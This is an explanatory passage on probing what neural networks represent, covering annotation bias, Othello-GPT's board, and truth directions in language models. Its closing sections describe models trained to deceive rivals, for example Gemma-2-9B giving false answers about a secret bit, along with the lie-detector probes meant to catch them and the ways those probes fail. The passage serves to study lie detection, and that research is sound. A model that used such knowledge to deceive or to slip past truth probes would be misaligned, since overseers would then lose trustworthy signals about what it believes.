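Annotators often save time by correcting a program's output instead of starting from scratch, so their annotations can also reflect how the program draws outlines. Singh and colleagues used SAM to redraw the masks in COCO, then checked those in the evaluation set by hand. The new masks changed the ranking of fifty existing models. Many of them are visibly better than the old ones, but they may also favour models that draw outlines the way SAM does.

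Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this kind of bias for dependency trees. *Anchoring* is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a value they have already seen. The researchers made three sets of reference trees for the same 360 sentences. For one set, a trained annotator started from scratch and another reviewed the result. For the other two, annotators reviewed the output of an automatic parser, Turbo for one set and RBG for the other. Reviewers did not know whether the trees they were correcting came from a person or a program. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser found the right head.

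| Reference trees | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Corrected RBG output | 88.7 | 91.2 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human reference trees, but each clearly outscored the other when measured against its own corrected output. Each also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human trees, so reviewers were accepting errors that both parsers made.

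To test whether the parsers were right and the people who started from scratch were wrong, Berzak and colleagues asked judges to compare the trees without knowing where they came from. Where the trees disagreed about a word's head, the judges preferred the version made from scratch 64% of the time over corrected Turbo output and 61% of the time over corrected RBG output. Their preference for the version made from scratch rose to about 78% when a reviewer had accepted a head that only one of the parsers proposed.

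Anchoring can inflate human agreement too. In an early experiment for the Penn Treebank, annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's tags. Berzak and colleagues had some people annotate 300 Penn Treebank sentences from scratch and others review the annotations. Agreement was 95.65% for tags and 94.17% for heads.

The linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on tags, higher than the human agreement of 95.65%. The probe was trained on the treebank's own tags and could learn its conventions, perhaps including habits of the program whose output annotators corrected. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean that ELMo understands parts of speech better than people do. Berzak and colleagues expect that more training and clearer guidelines could raise human agreement. Annotators of dependency trees may agree closely only because they all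 follow the same grammatical scheme.

### Reaction times instead of masks

Researchers can also compare models with people's behaviour rather than with a mask. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. The experiment used 255 photographs, each with four positions for the second dot, giving 1,020 trials. Each student saw each photograph with only one of the positions. The researchers mainly measured reaction time, which shows how difficult a judgement is even when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

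People answered correctly 90% of the time. They were faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when they were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference.

Adeli and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the average reaction time from a model's activations for the two patches under the dots, and tested it on held-out trials. To estimate a ceiling, they repeatedly split the students into two halves and correlated the halves' average times. The correlation was 0.42, and they divided each model's correlation with the half-groups by this number.

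A score of 1 therefore means that a model predicts the average times of half the students as well as the other half's averages do. This falls short of perfect prediction because both halves' averages are noisy. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a model that predicted the true average times exactly would correlate with either half at about √0.42 = 0.65. The last column uses this stricter ceiling.

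| Model | Correlation | Divided by 0.42 | Divided by 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.348 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| DINO | 0.298 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Transformer trained with labels | 0.249 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Convolutional network trained with labels | 0.197 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The order of the models is the same either way, but DINOv3 is much further from the ceiling than 0.83 suggests. (The convolutional network is an older type of vision model without attention.)

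Reaction times depend on distance and on whether the answer is "same" or "different", but DINOv3's predictions also correlated with reaction times within each of the four combinations of answer and distance, at 0.32 to 0.43. The model's activations therefore contain information about which judgements are hard beyond these two factors. Some of it may concern the photograph as a whole. All four trials with a photograph share the central dot, so if some were in the training data and others in the test data, the small network could have learned which photographs slow people down.

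Adeli and colleagues also tested what makes a model's activations useful for this task. They trained two label-trained transformers further so that the similarities between their patches matched those in DINOv3. This raised their scores on the 0.42 scale from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Matching only DINOv3's summary token left them at 0.59 and 0.58. The improvement therefore seems to come from the similarities between patches rather than from DINOv3's general description of the image.

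This is evidence for human-like grouping that a single mask can't provide, because a mask doesn't record which correct judgements are difficult. Like the same-object probes, it doesn't settle whether the models represent objects or only nearness and category. People also slow down when the photograph contains several objects of the same category, so a model that tends to confuse two dogs might predict human reaction times well because of that confusion.

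The benchmark also relies partly on human annotation. Adeli and colleagues used COCO's masks to choose the photographs and place the dots, and removed cases where the intended object was unclear. Students heard an error tone when their answer didn't match the annotation. The results therefore apply mainly to objects on which people already agree, and provide little evidence of whether a model would count a truck and its load as one object or two, where people differ.

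## The board inside a model trained on Othello moves

In a board game, the moves played so far determine what is on every square, so a short program can label the board without error. If a probe disagrees with these labels, the cause can't be annotators' carelessness or disagreement. But exact labels may still describe the board in terms the model doesn't use, as happened with Othello.

### Othello-GPT

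Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board, and black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to the other colour. If four squares in a row contain black, white, white and nothing, black can play on the empty square, and all four squares then hold black discs. A disc can flip many times, so knowing who placed it doesn't tell you its current colour.

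In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares that are free at the start, such as "C4". Its input includes no description of the grid, the two players or the flipping of discs. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

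The random-games model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this low error rate, because Li and colleagues also trained a model without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and it still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

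They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer, in percent. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so it could not compute the board from a random encoding of the moves alone. Training the model barely improved the linear probe's accuracy. Discs occupied 47% of the squares tested, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes did about that well or slightly better. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

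### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same random-games model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas their linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

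The two sets of labels contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. Suppose D3 holds a black disc that doesn't flip for several moves. Its colour label stays "black", but its other label alternates between "mine" and "theirs" with every turn. Write c for the colour (1 for black, −1 for white, 0 for an empty square) and s for the player to move (1 for black, −1 for white). Then

m = s × c

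is 1 for "mine", −1 for "theirs" and 0 for an empty square. Since s² = 1, it is also true that c = s × m. The conversion is a multiplication in both directions, and a linear probe can only add.

Suppose the activations contain s and m. A linear probe for "mine" simply reads m. A probe for "black" has to combine the two numbers:

| Player to move | Disc | s | m | s + m | Size of s + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
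| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| White | White | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | None | ±1 | 0 | ±1 | 1 |

Whatever weights a linear probe gives to s and m, its totals average 0 over the two black cases and also over the two white cases, so no threshold can separate black from white. The same-object probes for vision models had to multiply activations for a similar reason. A probe with two hidden units can separate them. One unit outputs s + m when that is positive, and the other outputs −(s + m) when that is positive. Their sum is the absolute value of s + m, which is 2 for black, 1 for empty and 0 for white.

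The nonlinear probe can predict colours almost perfectly whether the activations contain colours or only "mine" and "theirs", because it can learn the conversion itself. Its low error rate was therefore good evidence that the model has information about the board, but not of the form that information takes.

Labelling pieces "mine" and "theirs" suits the task better than labelling them by colour. A move is legal if it traps "theirs" between two of "mine", whoever is playing, so the model can apply one rule on every turn. With colours it would need one rule for black and another for white. Some of the model's attention heads also fit this coding, since they attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues say the coding seems sensible in hindsight, and take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

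They also question how much we learn about a model by calling its representation "linear". The gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of their distance. If a neuron's activation equals that square, the neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. Whether the representation counts as linear therefore depends on which quantity the researcher chose to look for.

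### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses its information about the board, Li and colleagues gave it the start of a game and chose a new state for one square. They adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded the new state. They had to repeat this in the later layers, because those layers also draw on unedited activations and can restore the original disc.

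Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. When N moves were legal on the edited board, the researchers took the model's N most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. For example, if the edited board allows C4, D3 and F5, and the model's top three moves are C4, D3 and E6, the model has made two errors, because E6 is illegal and F5 is missing.

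Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They added a multiple of their linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. The table shows the average number of errors, measured against the edited board.

| Experiment | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
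| Nanda: changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Errors come in pairs, since every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per edit means at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

Like the edits to BERT's dependency trees, these edits are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy or a deletion, because they had to change the output in a specific way. Very few changes would make the model predict exactly the moves that are legal on a board that contradicts the game it has just read. The unreachable boards are the most convincing case because no training game contains them, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow.

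Li and colleagues still couldn't tell from their edits which coding the model uses. On any turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "theirs" or the reverse, so a successful edit fits both descriptions. Nanda and colleagues' edits are better evidence about the coding because they used one fixed direction per square for both players' turns. In terms of colour, adding the same direction would have to make a disc black on one turn and white on the next.

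### The board without flips

The baselines in these studies were not very hard to beat. Nanda and colleagues report 61.8% accuracy for guessing the most common colour on each square at each point in the game. Their linear probe on an untrained network reached 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty".

Garg calculated stricter floors from summaries of the moves. The simplest summary contains only the square and the number of moves so far. A richer one adds whether anyone has played on the square, who did so and how long ago. The richer summary describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped, so only a score above its floor is evidence that the model accounts for flips. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

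| Labels and probe | Accuracy | Share of headroom above the simple floor | Share above the no-flips floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 0.74 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The simple floor is 0.62 for both sets of labels, while the no-flips floor is 0.80 for black and white and 0.81 for mine and theirs. A linear probe for black and white therefore does worse than a summary that ignores flips. Garg also gave a linear probe both the no-flips summary and the model's activations. Adding the activations to the summary did not improve accuracy for black and white, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 for mine and theirs.

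The 45% for colours in the middle row seems to reflect how hard it is to learn the conversion from few examples, rather than the share of flips that the model gets right. Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original study, where the nonlinear probe reached 98.3%. Against Garg's stricter floor, that score would recover about 90% of the headroom, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different test positions. With as little data as the colour probe, Garg's linear probe for mine and theirs recovered 92%. Garg adds that a summary approximating flips would raise the floor and lower all these shares.

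### Two routes to the same board

Predicting legal moves can be a poor test of whether a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A model that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, but its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

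They proposed two tests that use longer continuations. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The *compression* test takes two move sequences that lead to the same board and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different boards and finds the shortest continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after one sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the distinctions made by the model that are correct under the rules.

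Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan.

| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

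The random-games model, which Nanda and colleagues studied, passed almost perfectly. The championship model failed both tests, as did the taxi model trained on shortest routes. The taxi model trained on random walks failed only on compression. Both taxi models had done very well on ordinary tests, where nearly all their next turns were legal and a linear probe found the current intersection 91% and 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the map contained streets with physically impossible directions. Similarly, GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles it was given but scored only 0.21 on compression.

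The championship model's score of 0.00 probably exaggerates its failure. It learned to predict what experts play, so it may give a legal but bad move a probability below 1%. The compression test samples 30 long continuations for each pair of sequences, and the model fails if a single move falls below that 1% threshold after one sequence but not after the other. Small differences in probability could therefore make it fail.

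Another experiment avoids this problem by checking only whether the moves a model chooses are legal. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves at random. With a 10% chance of replacement at each move, 97% of the random-games model's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the championship model's. The championship model evidently loses track of what is legal once a game departs from expert play. This would have been hard to predict from its nonlinear probe's error rate of 9.4%.

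### Learning something new about the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model relies on the board when it learns a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on 100 labelled move sequences. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should vary independently. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scaled the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

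They tested five types of network, each with and without earlier training on Othello moves.

| Network | Same board, without / with Othello training | Different boards, without / with Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 |

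None of the five models came close to perfect scores. Training on Othello made all of them except the transformer treat sequences that lead to the same board more alike. It also made all five worse at separating different boards, and the transformer got much worse.

Vafa and colleagues found a pattern that partly explains this. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and all the trained networks were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When they trained a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

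These results don't contradict the edits to Othello-GPT. The networks were different and possibly weaker, since the paper says in one place that about 90% of their top predictions were legal and in another that nearly 100% were. All the test sequences also came from ten-move openings that reached the same board through different move orders, so the boards were unusually similar. More importantly, the test measures what a network learns most easily, not what it computes when predicting moves. A network could compute the whole board while predicting a move and still learn the random labels from its list of legal moves, which its final layers have to produce anyway. The 2025 test can't favour either coding of the discs, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

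### Seven more models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, learned to predict Othello moves. When trained on all the random games, each predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to generate two moves in a row, their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%. So the ability to predict legal moves is not limited to one small transformer.

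Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's. After this alignment, the activations had cosine similarities of 69% to 97%, which the two researchers consider stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. But they compared the models only with each other, and two models can have similar activations because both track the number of moves so far, the latest move or the set of legal moves. The models had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time. These models can't have had an accurate board and used it well, so the similarity seems to require much less than that.

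### Many local rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how Othello-GPT computes its predictions by searching automatically for neurons that follow rules about the board. They describe one that Lin and others had found in 2024, which follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs". For each neuron, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

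They tested the rules by switching neurons off. For each square, they chose neurons whose rule described one line of discs that makes a move there legal. As a control, they used positions where a different line made the same move legal. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with the chosen line and in 8% of the controls. The neurons therefore matter for the patterns their rules describe, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability from falling that far.

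A model can have both a collection of heuristics and a representation of the board, although such findings are sometimes taken to mean that it has only the heuristics. Vafa and colleagues cite similar work in support of their own results. The heuristics take the states of individual squares as input, and Othello's own rules are local too, so any program that lists the legal moves has to check one line of discs at a time. A set of heuristics that bypassed the squares' states would count against a board representation.

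The model may have some rules of that kind for the second half of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, increasingly so towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a rough rule may be enough. The model still seems to use the board, though, because edits in this half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

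The evidence thus supports the claim that the model trained on random games tracks whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, and uses this to predict legal moves, though it may sometimes use a quicker method. Few of the earlier cases could support a claim like this. The claim doesn't extend to the championship model, and researchers found the coding only after changing the labels, even though the original labels contained no errors.

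## Directions that separate true statements from false ones

People can label simple factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Poland" (false), almost as reliably as a program labels an Othello board. But several other properties divide such statements in nearly the same way, so a probe trained on correct labels can still learn one of those properties instead of truth.

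Researchers look for representations of truth in activations because language models often write false statements. The text alone doesn't show whether a model lacked the right information or had it and wrote something else.

### Finding the direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates to make sets of short statements that placed cities in countries, translated Spanish words or compared numbers. To decide which activations to read, they gave Llama-2-13B a prompt containing the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced single activations with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacements at the end of the statement made the model more likely to call it true, so they read the activations at the full stop.

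They then averaged the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻). The *truth direction* is the difference,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and a statement with activations x gets the score θᵀx, the sum of the products of the two lists' entries. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0), and the point halfway between the averages scores 4. A new statement with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so the probe calls it true. The second activation has no effect, because it doesn't differ between the two groups on average.

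Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model trained only to predict text might form such a direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model can better predict what comes next if it represents whether the text so far is true. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts first, and its activations separated true statements from false ones along a line only much later. If real models learn this way, they predict better by representing whether a text is reliable, which is close to whether its statements are true but not the same.

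### What usually goes with truth

| Correlate | A statement on which it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Commonly believed | "Humans have five senses" |
| Likely as text | "The city of Paris is not in France" |
| Expected from the model | "The Earth is flat", when a prompt asks the model to play a flat-earther |

The statement about five senses comes from a real dataset, which labels it true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, cite it as a case where the label follows common belief. They point out that a probe learns to predict labels, and list properties other than truth that would predict those labels just as well on the usual data, such as "true and easily verified online" or "believed by most Westerners".

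Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement is true and the log probability that Llama-2-70B gives its text. For statements about cities, the correlation was 0.85. For their negations it was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. For statements about Spanish translations it was 0.95, and for their negations −0.89.

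The wording of a statement can also reveal whether it is true. Garg trained classifiers only on the words and letter sequences of these statements. The classifiers scored near chance on most of the sets, but reached 0.99 and 0.97 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe's score of 0.99 on those statements is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

### Adding "not"

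Negation provides a simple separating test, since it reverses a statement's truth and leaves most of its words in place. Levinstein and Herrmann used it on a method that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier in 2023. They trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA-30B, using statements about several topics, and tested them on a topic left out of the training. These are the accuracies, in percent, for one of the later layers:

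| Topic tested | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

The probes transferred well to a new topic but did worse than chance once the statements contained "not". A probe unaffected by "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so it would be right about 18% of the time on negated facts. The actual accuracy of 37.3% suggests that negation affected the probe's answers to some extent, but not in the right way.

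The last column is weaker evidence about the model because those probes had also trained on the un-negated versions of the test statements. A network with three hidden layers may have memorised the labels of some of these statements, and those labels would be wrong for the negations.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the activations do contain a general truth direction, but that affirmative statements alone can't isolate it. On their account, truth occupies two dimensions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that varies with truth is then roughly

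t·g + t·p·q,

where g is the general direction and q is one whose sign depends on negation. Take g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2):

| Statement | t | p | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Poland | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) |

The difference of averages is (2, 4) for the two affirmative statements. A probe using that direction scores "Paris is not in Poland" at 2 − 8 = −6 and "Paris is not in France" at 6, so it gets both wrong. The difference for all four statements is (2, 0), and a probe using that direction classifies every one correctly. *Truth is Universal* reports this two-dimensional structure in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families.

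The product t·p is 1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the statement contains "not". The direction q therefore behaves like a correlate of truth that Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Truth is the product of association and negation, and a linear probe can't multiply the two, as the black and white discs in Othello showed. A linear probe that succeeds on all four kinds of statement must therefore be using a combination of the two that the model has already computed.

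Garg compared Marks and Tegmark's published results with those of classifiers that saw only the wording of the statements. Both methods were trained on one set of statements and tested on another. The figures are accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
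| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the probes detect something close to truth. Words learned from number comparisons don't help with Spanish, yet the probes recovered 94% of the headroom there. Likelihood can't explain the second row, because the likelier negated translations are mostly false, so a probe that tracked likelihood would have failed.

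In the last two rows, the training data contained statements of only one form, and the cues reversed in the test. The smaller model's probe was wrong on 93% of the "smaller than" statements, as if it had learned to check whether the first number was larger. Using a larger model did not prevent such failures. On negated statements about cities, the 70B model's probe fell below chance while the 13B model's did not. Mixing opposite forms in the training data made much more difference than model size.

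### Searching without labels

If labels bring in human beliefs, one might try to do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) in 2022 on the idea that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. For each question, one writes a text that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". A probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

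The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Before training, one subtracts the average activation of the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word a text ends with.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. If it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others, both terms of the loss are zero. The property a probe finds must therefore depend on something besides the loss, such as how prominent the property is in the activations.

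Their experiments confirmed this. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels then classified the reviews at chance level. The other two methods had mostly learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", as had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer.

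In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, which is a simpler explanation than a representation of Alice's beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann had found a similar problem with plain sentences and their negations. Their CCS probes had very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. In one layer, the probe's average output was 0.99 for sentences without "not" and 0.01 for sentences with it. The probe had therefore learned to detect negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's average activation.

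*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step so that the subtraction also removes other prominent features. This should help against additions like "Banana", but the proof still applies to any features that remain.

### One probe, two labels

Labels don't solve the problem if two of them coincide. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each trial therefore has two labels, the true bit and the expected answer.

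On trials with an ally, the truth label and the expected-answer label are always equal. A truth probe and an expected-answer probe fitted on these trials are therefore the same probe, because they use the same activations and the same labels. Its accuracy on further ally trials can't show which of the two it measures. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

With a rival the labels are always opposite, and the probe's two scores are then tied together. The measure here is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen example labelled 1 gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen example labelled 0, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random scores have 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking has 0. Here are four invented rival trials:

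| Trial | True bit | Expected answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

For the true bit, A and B should score higher than C and D. Of the four pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D), only B–D is in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.25. For the expected answer, C and D should score higher than A and B. The pairs are the same but the right order is reversed, so three of the four are now correct and the AUROC is 0.75. Every pair counts towards exactly one of the two labels, and therefore

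AUROC (expected answer) = 1 − AUROC (truth).

In any model, any truth probe that scores far below chance is also a very good probe of the expected answer, judged by the same scores.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it gave the false answer in every rival trial. A probe fitted on ally trials alone had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The model still represented the bit, since a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, where the labels differ, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

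The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. The second probe was also trained on about 700 examples and the first on about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them using equal numbers. The result shows that the bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

A variant of the experiment partly addresses the possibility that the model simply copied the bit from the prompt. The variant's prompt describes two queues and a rule for comparing them, and the model has to infer the bit. In the Gemma model from the main experiment, the stated bit was readable by layer 4. In another version of Gemma, prompted to deceive rivals, the inferred bit could be read only at chance accuracy through layer 16, but perfectly in later layers. That makes direct copying unlikely in the variant,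 but the variant doesn't reproduce the main result because none of the models tested on it reliably gave rivals false answers.

When the labels for two properties coincide, they also don't determine which property a probe will track. Two models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes fitted on their ally trials had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

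### Playing a part

Chat models are usually trained to answer truthfully and to follow instructions, so for most prompts the true answer is also the expected one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used role-play to separate the true answer from the expected one. They asked three models to answer as an ordinary assistant and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested eight published probes on the answers.

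Most of the probes seemed to work, but a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used, because the false answers all came after a prompt that set up a character and the true answers after the ordinary prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

Three added tests each put truth in conflict with one of its correlates. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more likely text. In the second, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false. In the third, the prompt is "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and the test compares the correct but disobedient "(13)" with the wrong but obedient "[11]".

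The table gives AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was fitted on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
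| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the obedience test, the true answer is always the disobedient one, so Jayabahu's identity applies, and the probe that scores 0.032 for truth scores 0.968 for obedience. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test. The exception scored 0.956 on it but 0.000 on the character's belief.

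The new probe was fitted on affirmative statements, negated statements and questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. This remedy follows from Jayabahu's argument, since truth and the expected answer differ in part of the fitting data. The probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The score of 0.976 is more informative, because none of the 15 characters appeared in the fitting data.

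Even so, the researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the truth and the assistant's usual answer coincide, and we can't tell from this score which of them the probe measures. Truth probably has other correlates too. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three correlate tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

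### One direction or many

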